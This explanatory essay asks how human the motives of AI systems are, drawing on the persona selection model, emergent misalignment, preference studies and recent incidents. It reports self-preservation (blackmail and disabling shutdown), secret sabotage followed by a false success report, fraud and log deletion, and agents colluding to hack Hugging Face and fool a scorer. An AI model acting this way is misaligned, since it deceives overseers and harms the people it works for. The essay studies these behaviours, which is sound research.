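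An AI might also lack a lasting goal. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences. Whether a machine wants anything may not matter, because the coffee robot would disable its off switch either way. But the argument that it would do so assumes that something steadily directs its choices towards an outcome. A system that changes its aim whenever a user changes the subject may have little reason to protect its future.

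Instrumental convergence is a good reason to watch for resistance in systems that pursue long-term goals in the open world, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine will resist. Researchers can test how often current models do.

### A brain's way of learning without its social drives

Byrnes, the AI researcher who compared brain emulation with emulating old video games, thinks brain-like AI could turn out ruthless, even though it might seem to be a safe compromise between an emulation and an alien mind.

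He divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, starts life with very little knowledge and learns from experience. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives and signals to the larger one which results were good or bad. In the equation for learning from reward, the smaller system supplies the reward, r, and the larger one learns to predict it.

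AI companies would have good reason to copy the brain's learning system, since it could pick up a new job from a few examples, but less reason to copy human drives. A company that wants an AI to make money can define the AI's reward as profit. The AI would then learn about people as quickly as a child does, including what pleases and frightens them, but nothing would make it feel bad about hurting them.

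Copying human social drives would be difficult even for a company that wanted to. A hunger drive can respond to a hormone in the blood, but no hormone indicates whether a friend is disappointed. A child has to learn what disappointment looks like. The inborn system must then somehow recognise what the child has learned, even though each brain learns and stores it differently. Neuroscientists don't yet know how this works, and Byrnes thinks they should try to find out before anyone builds brain-like AI.

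Eth draws a similar conclusion and attributes the original argument to Bostrom. He sketches a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the brain. Systems become less safe as they become more brain-like, because their workings are messier and harder to align with chosen values. Safety rises steeply only when the copy is close enough to include human values. The curve is his judgement, not a measurement, but it explains why partial success at copying a brain could be worse than none.

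Byrnes's division is controversial because neuroscientists disagree about how much is built into the cortex at birth. If the cortex contains some of the machinery for sympathy, a company that copied it might copy that machinery too. The company could also raise the AI among people and reward it for treating them well, though the AI might learn only to appear considerate. The argument applies less directly to language models. During pretraining they learn to continue human text, not to collect a reward, so they may pick up patterns of sympathy from what people wrote.

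### Does "not a copy" mean "not like us"?

The argument's conclusion is only that nobody can assume a strong AI will have human motives. People easily slip from this to the claim that it won't have them, which doesn't follow. In the same way, even if a girl with French parents will speak French, a girl whose parents aren't French may have learned it at school.

An engineered AI could also acquire human motives without inheriting them. Its designers might reward it for acting kindly, or it might absorb the motives people express in their writing. Some situations might produce similar motives in quite different systems. For example, an AI that has to work with the same partners for years might learn to care about its reputation, even though it never lived in a tribe.

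Learning that an AI is engineered tells us more about its motives if we had expected an emulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulation has a 95% chance of having broadly human motives and an engineered system has a 30% chance. Someone who thought the two kinds of AI equally likely would start with an estimate of 62.5% and drop to 30% on learning that the AI was engineered. Someone who had given emulation only a 1% chance would start at 30.65%, so their estimate would barely change. Since few people now expect emulation to come first, their estimates depend almost entirely on the figure for engineered systems. That figure has to come from studying how people train these systems and how the systems then behave, since knowing that nobody copied a brain isn't enough to determine it.

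An AI could also have some human motives without having others. One trained on human writing might have something like curiosity or a wish to please but nothing like hunger. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the fear that training produces a mix of strange drives that lead to good behaviour in training but to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. It takes this fear seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AI of intermediate ability. An AI's motives don't have to be human in every respect to be safe, and ordinary human motives can be dangerous.

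An AI's lack of a human brain is also as much a reason to doubt that it has the motives we hope for as the ones we fear. Pinker, Zador and LeCun use it to rule out an inborn wish to dominate. The same reasoning removes the usual grounds for expecting an AI to be grateful to its makers, to pity people who suffer or to be ashamed of breaking a promise, because people evolved those motives too. Without evidence about the particular system, fearing that a mistreated AI will take revenge is the same mistake as trusting it to repay kindness.

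LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* quotes two arguments that Yudkowsky used to illustrate the fallacy. The first is that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we shouldn't build it. The second is that a powerful AI could cure diseases and save millions of lives, so we should. Both infer what the AI will do from what it could do, and leave out what it would want. The name comes from a joke that people with enough computing power will fill the future with giant cheesecakes just because they can.

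People can just as easily assume too little about an AI. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against picturing an AI as a runaway lawn mower that destroys things without noticing. A system good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. Whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on its motives, which we can't infer from its lack of a human brain or from the fact that it is a machine.

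## How human are the motives that present AI systems show?

The distinction between emulation and engineering covers how people build a mind, but not what the mind learns from. Language models learn from text in which people want things, scheme to get them and sometimes regret it. An engineered model may therefore pick up human-like motives even though its design does not copy the brain.

### From many characters to one

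In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest account of how this could happen. All three work at Anthropic, and they say that others had the main ideas before them.

Their account starts with pretraining. To predict a text, a model often has to predict what the people in it will do. In one of their examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing he wants it himself. A model can continue this story sensibly only if it represents what each person knows and wants. The same is true of speeches, letters and online arguments. By the end of pretraining, the model can write as an enormous range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and the AIs of science fiction.

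At this stage none of the characters is special. If a text begins with a pirate talking, the model continues as a pirate. To make a chatbot, developers format text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. They then train it on many such conversations to make helpful and honest replies more likely. Marks and colleagues argue that this later training mainly determines which character the Assistant is, and that the character's traits explain most of what the chatbot does.

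Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of training, which rewards results. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the better scores. Suppose four attempts at a programming task score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The two scores of 1 are above the average of 0.5, so training makes both of those attempts more likely. If one of them solved the problem and the other fooled the scoring program, training still reinforces them equally, because the calculation uses only the scores and not what a person would have wanted.

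Marks and colleagues expect even this kind of training to reuse existing characters, because adapting one is easier than developing new goal-directed machinery. They compare it to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. But some networks have had no human character to adapt. They started from random parameters, saw no human games, and learned through reinforcement learning to play chess and Go better than any person.

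### Three explanations for one act

Suppose a model disables a program that was about to switch it off. It may be imitating human text, since fictional AIs usually resist shutdown. It may have an instrumental reason, like a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off. Or it may be repeating a habit from training, where it scored higher when it got past obstacles to finishing a task.

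Changing the circumstances might show which explanation is right, though watching the act once doesn't. If the AI's resistance is an imitation, it should depend on details that matter to a story, such as the AI's name or the tone of the emails it reads, even if the consequences of resisting stay the same. If the AI resists for an instrumental reason, it should stop when resisting no longer helps, for instance because the task is finished. If resisting is a rewarded habit, it should be strongest in tasks that look like the training tasks, and it may continue even when it is pointless.

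The explanations can also be true at the same time. A model might play a character who plans carefully, and training might have rewarded it for doing so.

### Insecure code and a change of character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant added a security flaw to the code without telling the user. They then asked it about other subjects. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious, and some of these expressed a wish to harm or rule over people. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code.

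Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, in which the probability of each character is multiplied by how likely that character is to produce the training example. Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
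| Careful helper | 90% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 2% | 23% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 65% |

If the user has asked for the flaw, all three characters are about equally likely to point it out, so the example is weak evidence of which one is writing.

Other experiments fit the same explanation. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. A separate team found a pattern of activity inside versions of GPT-4o that had turned malicious. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it made the bad behaviour more or less common.

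In the online discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, a critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code mean well and don't know any better, so if the model had become careless but not malicious, supporters would have said that training had selected that character. One of the post's authors replied that most of the flaws in the code were too blatant to be honest mistakes, and that the theory only requires malice to become more common than before.

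The calculation shows why they disagree. Suppose 39% of the characters are careless programmers who add such flaws 20% of the time, and 60% are careful helpers. The malicious share then rises from 1% to only 6%. It rises in both versions, as the author said, but the size of the rise depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The critic is right that predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

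Even so, imitation is a much better explanation of this experiment than the alternatives. Adding flaws to code gives a model no instrumental reason to want power over people, and a habit learned from programming examples should mostly have affected programming.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether models' preferences were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two events at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

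They then looked for a set of values that would reproduce the answers. Each event has an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for answers that vary from one occasion to the next. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%.

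The larger the model, the better such values fitted its choices. The largest models had circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in less than 1% of the sets of three options that the team checked. When the team asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences look human. When models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. On such a curve, a sum that arrives in t months is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its face value. If k is 0.2, $1,100 next month is worth $917 today, so $1,000 now is better. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,100 is worth $306, so the larger sum is better. Many people also switch to the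 larger sum when both payments are delayed.

More strangely, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the ten-to-one figure may exaggerate a mild tendency. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, with a different b for each country. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then balance one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln(10) is about 0.46. But with the variances used above, a gap of 0.46 means that GPT-4o would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time.

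Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give a more general reason for caution. They found that the cultural preferences of leading models changed a good deal with the format of the question. A model's preferences on some cultural matters also poorly predicted its preferences on others, and its answers became erratic when they prompted it to take a particular point of view. They showed that a researcher who runs a narrow set of experiments and selects the evidence can reach misleading conclusions. Their questions differed from those of Mazeika and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other. A model may rank 500 events consistently when every question has the same form but differently when the form changes.

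Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference even when nobody had asked for one. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model two tasks and says a coin toss will decide between them. Heads leads to an easy question about dice, and tails leads to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the model before its later training usually gave heads and tails about the same probability.

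A simple version of the persona account doesn't easily explain this result, because the Assistant's character shouldn't affect how a user's coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. Either way, the preference appeared only after the later training, so it didn't come straight from human text.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' preferences resemble one another mainly because of their pretraining data. That would support the imitation explanation, but AI companies also train their assistants in similar ways, which could produce similar preferences. Running the 500-event test on the same models before and after this later training would help separate the two explanations.

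The larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values. An agent has an instrumental reason to protect its goals, but people also dislike the idea of somebody rewriting their values, and they write about it. To separate these explanations, researchers could, for instance, tell a model that wants to save a forest that the forest will survive if the model lets somebody remove its interest in forests, and won't otherwise. The model should accept if its reason for protecting its values is instrumental, but it might refuse if it is imitating people's attachment to their own values.

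### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's best-known experiment on self-preservation, from 2025, is set in a fictional company called Summit Bridge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI monitoring the company's email finds out that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and is about to shut the AI down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs in one version of the test, and models from other companies often did the same.

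The test scenario reads like a thriller. The emails contain a threat, a secret and very little else, so anyone who has read a few novels can guess what happens next. This is a reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of what the model would do in a real office. The result still matters, because a model that follows a thriller's plot could do real damage if it has access to real email.

An instrumental reason explains only part of what happened. In one variation, the researchers told the AI that its replacement would share its goals. An agent that cared only about those goals should have accepted being replaced, as the coffee robot would if a more reliable robot were available, but many models still resorted to blackmail at least sometimes.

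*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the behaviour came from. It considers two ways training might have encouraged the behaviour by accident, and a third possibility, that Anthropic's safety training had left a gap. That training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any cases in which Claude used tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model might fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

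They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In a related test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI wasn't named Claude. An AI's name doesn't affect whether sabotage would help it, so this suggests imitation. The team also trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. If reinforcement learning had been rewarding the bad behaviour, more of it might have undone such improvements, but it didn't.

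These experiments don't prove that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people, because good examples might have improved the model's behaviour whatever the cause. A more direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same data, except with stories about rebellious AIs removed for one of them, and compare how they behave. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others that comes close to this. In that study, adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistants behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made them behave better.

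Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on reasons for good behaviour changed its behaviour more than training it on examples alone. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios resembling the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about the user's dilemma worked just as well with far less data, even though the AI never has to act itself in those conversations.

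Seeing whether a model's behavior carries over to very different situations helps to distinguish a motive from a habit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail tests, and it almost stopped blackmailing people. But in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned, in part, how to act in such scenarios, while what Opus 4.5 had learned applied more widely.

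Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of OpenAI's models often disabled the shutdown program. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under explicit instructions, so the conflicting instructions explain much of the result but perhaps not all.

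Two changes to Palisade's test could separate the three explanations. If the shutdown came after the last problem, a model with an instrumental reason to resist would no longer have one, while a model imitating a frightened AI would resist as much as before. If the task were one that training rarely rewarded, such as writing a condolence letter, a model repeating a habit should resist less.

### Emotions that affect what a model does

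Chatbots often sound emotional. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and joy when they fix a difficult program. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did.

Some of the internal patterns behind a model's manner of speaking also affect what it does. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. If researchers strengthen the one for flattery, for example, the model flatters more. In 2026 Anthropic reported finding patterns in Claude that represent emotional concepts. When researchers strengthened the one for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone or to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve.

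Imitation explains Gemini's panic well. In human writing, desperate people do rash things, so a model that represents a character as desperate should predict rash acts. Panic gave Gemini no advantage in the game, so it is unlikely to have been instrumental, and training for good results should have discouraged it. Joy is harder to interpret because users may give higher ratings to a cheerful assistant. If ratings cause the joy, it should become rarer when developers stop training on them, while panic should be unaffected.

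These patterns may look human, but they occur without the racing heart and stress hormones that accompany an emotion in a person. Using the patterns to change Claude's behaviour doesn't show whether it feels anything.

Some of what models imitate isn't human behavior. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. No training at Anthropic would reward that goal, but it is the standard example in writing about dangerous AI. A model trained on human text therefore learns both how people behave and how people imagine machines behave.

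### Sabotage and fraud in newer models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new tests on models released up to the middle of that year. One test is set in a fictional AI laboratory, where a team plans to remove the parts of a model's internal activity connected with introspection. The AI agent working for the team finds messages in which it has already objected that the change might leave the model unable to say that it withdraws its consent. The project leader has overruled the objection.

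The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one secret case, it made sure that the planned change had no effect and then reported a successful run. It had reasoned that open resistance would fail because the team would notice and start again. The other eleven models each interfered openly in between 2 and 13 runs. Of these, only Kimi K2.6 also acted secretly, in one run.

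Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. They were looking for failures, and they had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test doesn't seem to have changed its behavior much, though the numbers are very small.

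Gemini's planning was instrumental, since it chose secrecy as a means of stopping the experiment, but that doesn't explain why it tried to stop it. The scenario had given it two months of work on the project, a position of trust and a history of principled objections, so it may have just continued playing a conscientious employee whose objections are ignored. Researchers could test this by replacing the objections in the message history with a trivial one, such as a dislike of the project's file names. If Gemini still sabotaged the experiment, concern for other models would explain little of its behavior.

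Another of their scenarios suggests that some apparent motives aren't very steady. A founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to send investors a misleading notice about the money they will get back. In one run the model sent the notice and later removed a record of a payment to the founder. In another it recognised the problem and refused. In a third it sent the notice, discovered stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors without telling the founder. The situations were nearly identical, so it would be hard to attribute any one motive to the model.

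### Chasing the score

The least human motive in recent evidence is the pursuit of a score. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and together broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that they did this to steal the solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

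METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and they spent six days studying what the agents had written and done.

In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and had a general way of cheating on the tasks within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs. A wish for a high score would explain all that effort, but a wish to get the solutions doesn't by itself.

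People cheat in tests too, but usually to get something else. A student who steals an exam paper wants the qualification so that she can get a job or please her parents. As far as anyone can tell, the agents had nothing to gain beyond the high score itself. A human hacker who had broken into a well-known company might also have looked for money or boasted about it afterwards.

The most natural explanation is a habit rewarded in training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, including tricks that fool the scorer. Imitation may have supplied some of the methods and the team spirit, since people write a lot about hacking contests. If the agents' goal was a high score, they also had an instrumental reason to fool the scorer, but that doesn't explain why they had that goal.

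Researchers could tell the agents that nobody will record the score and that an honest failure is more useful than a false success. If the agents wanted a high score only because they believed that OpenAI wanted one, they should stop trying to fool the scorer. If they were repeating a habit, many would continue. If they were playing the role of hackers, they should lose interest when the same scoring system is used for bookkeeping tasks.

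At least one agent noticed that another was probably doing something malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*. Its refusal looks more like an ordinary human scruple than the other agents' behaviour does. The agents therefore didn't all act on the same motive, although they were taking the same test.

The evidence about their motives has limits. The investigators had only a few days, and a commenter in the same discussion criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms on their access. What agents write while they work may also misrepresent why they act. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind their most serious incidents and how training produced them. These investigations would be more informative if companies could run the same test on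 the model before and after reinforcement learning.

### Will more reinforcement learning make motives less human?

If score-seeking comes from reinforcement learning, more of that training may leave less of the human character. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it will. They didn't notice their account becoming less useful as developers greatly increased this kind of training in 2025, but they accept that a model could develop goals that belong to none of its characters.

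They describe a simple way this could happen. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, until it finds one the user likes. None of the characters would want to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would steer towards holding it. Similarly, a model could hide a fact without any of its characters lying, by switching to one who doesn't know it.

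*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critic's essay, accepts that the persona account roughly fits today's models but expects it to fail for superintelligent ones. A friendly character can influence which plans a model thinks of and which it chooses. For example, a robot with Claude's character won't kick a baby out of its way to reach the coffee machine. But no human text shows how a kind superintelligence would handle problems that people can't understand. Developers would have to train the model beyond human examples using programming and maths problems, which is not how people develop their values.

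In the discussion that followed, the author suggested how human patterns might fade. If a model's reasoning varies in quality from one attempt to the next, the parts of the network that learned to predict people would be most active when the reasoning is at a familiar human level, and less active in the rare attempts that are better than any person's. Since training rewards the better attempts, it would gradually strengthen other parts of the network.

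Another commenter agreed that this might happen but doubted that it would produce new goals. Rewarding a model for good mathematics strengthens skills it can use for any purpose, and the model still takes its purpose from the user's instructions. The rewards probably also strengthen human traits such as diligence. The commenter worried more that further reinforcement learning could make a model reason relentlessly, like the single-minded machines of fiction, and lead it to imitate their motives too.

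The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the essay's side, since the agents pursued the score with a persistence that their instructions hardly explain. It doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has published a comparison with the same agents at an earlier stage of training. If the essay is right, a model's preferences, reactions to shutdown and emotional language should become steadily less human as reinforcement learning continues, even in conversations that have nothing to do with scores. If the commenter is right, the model should become more skilful and persistent, but its aims should still follow its instructions and the kind of character it plays. AI companies could test these predictions by running the same tests on the copies of their models that they save throughout training.
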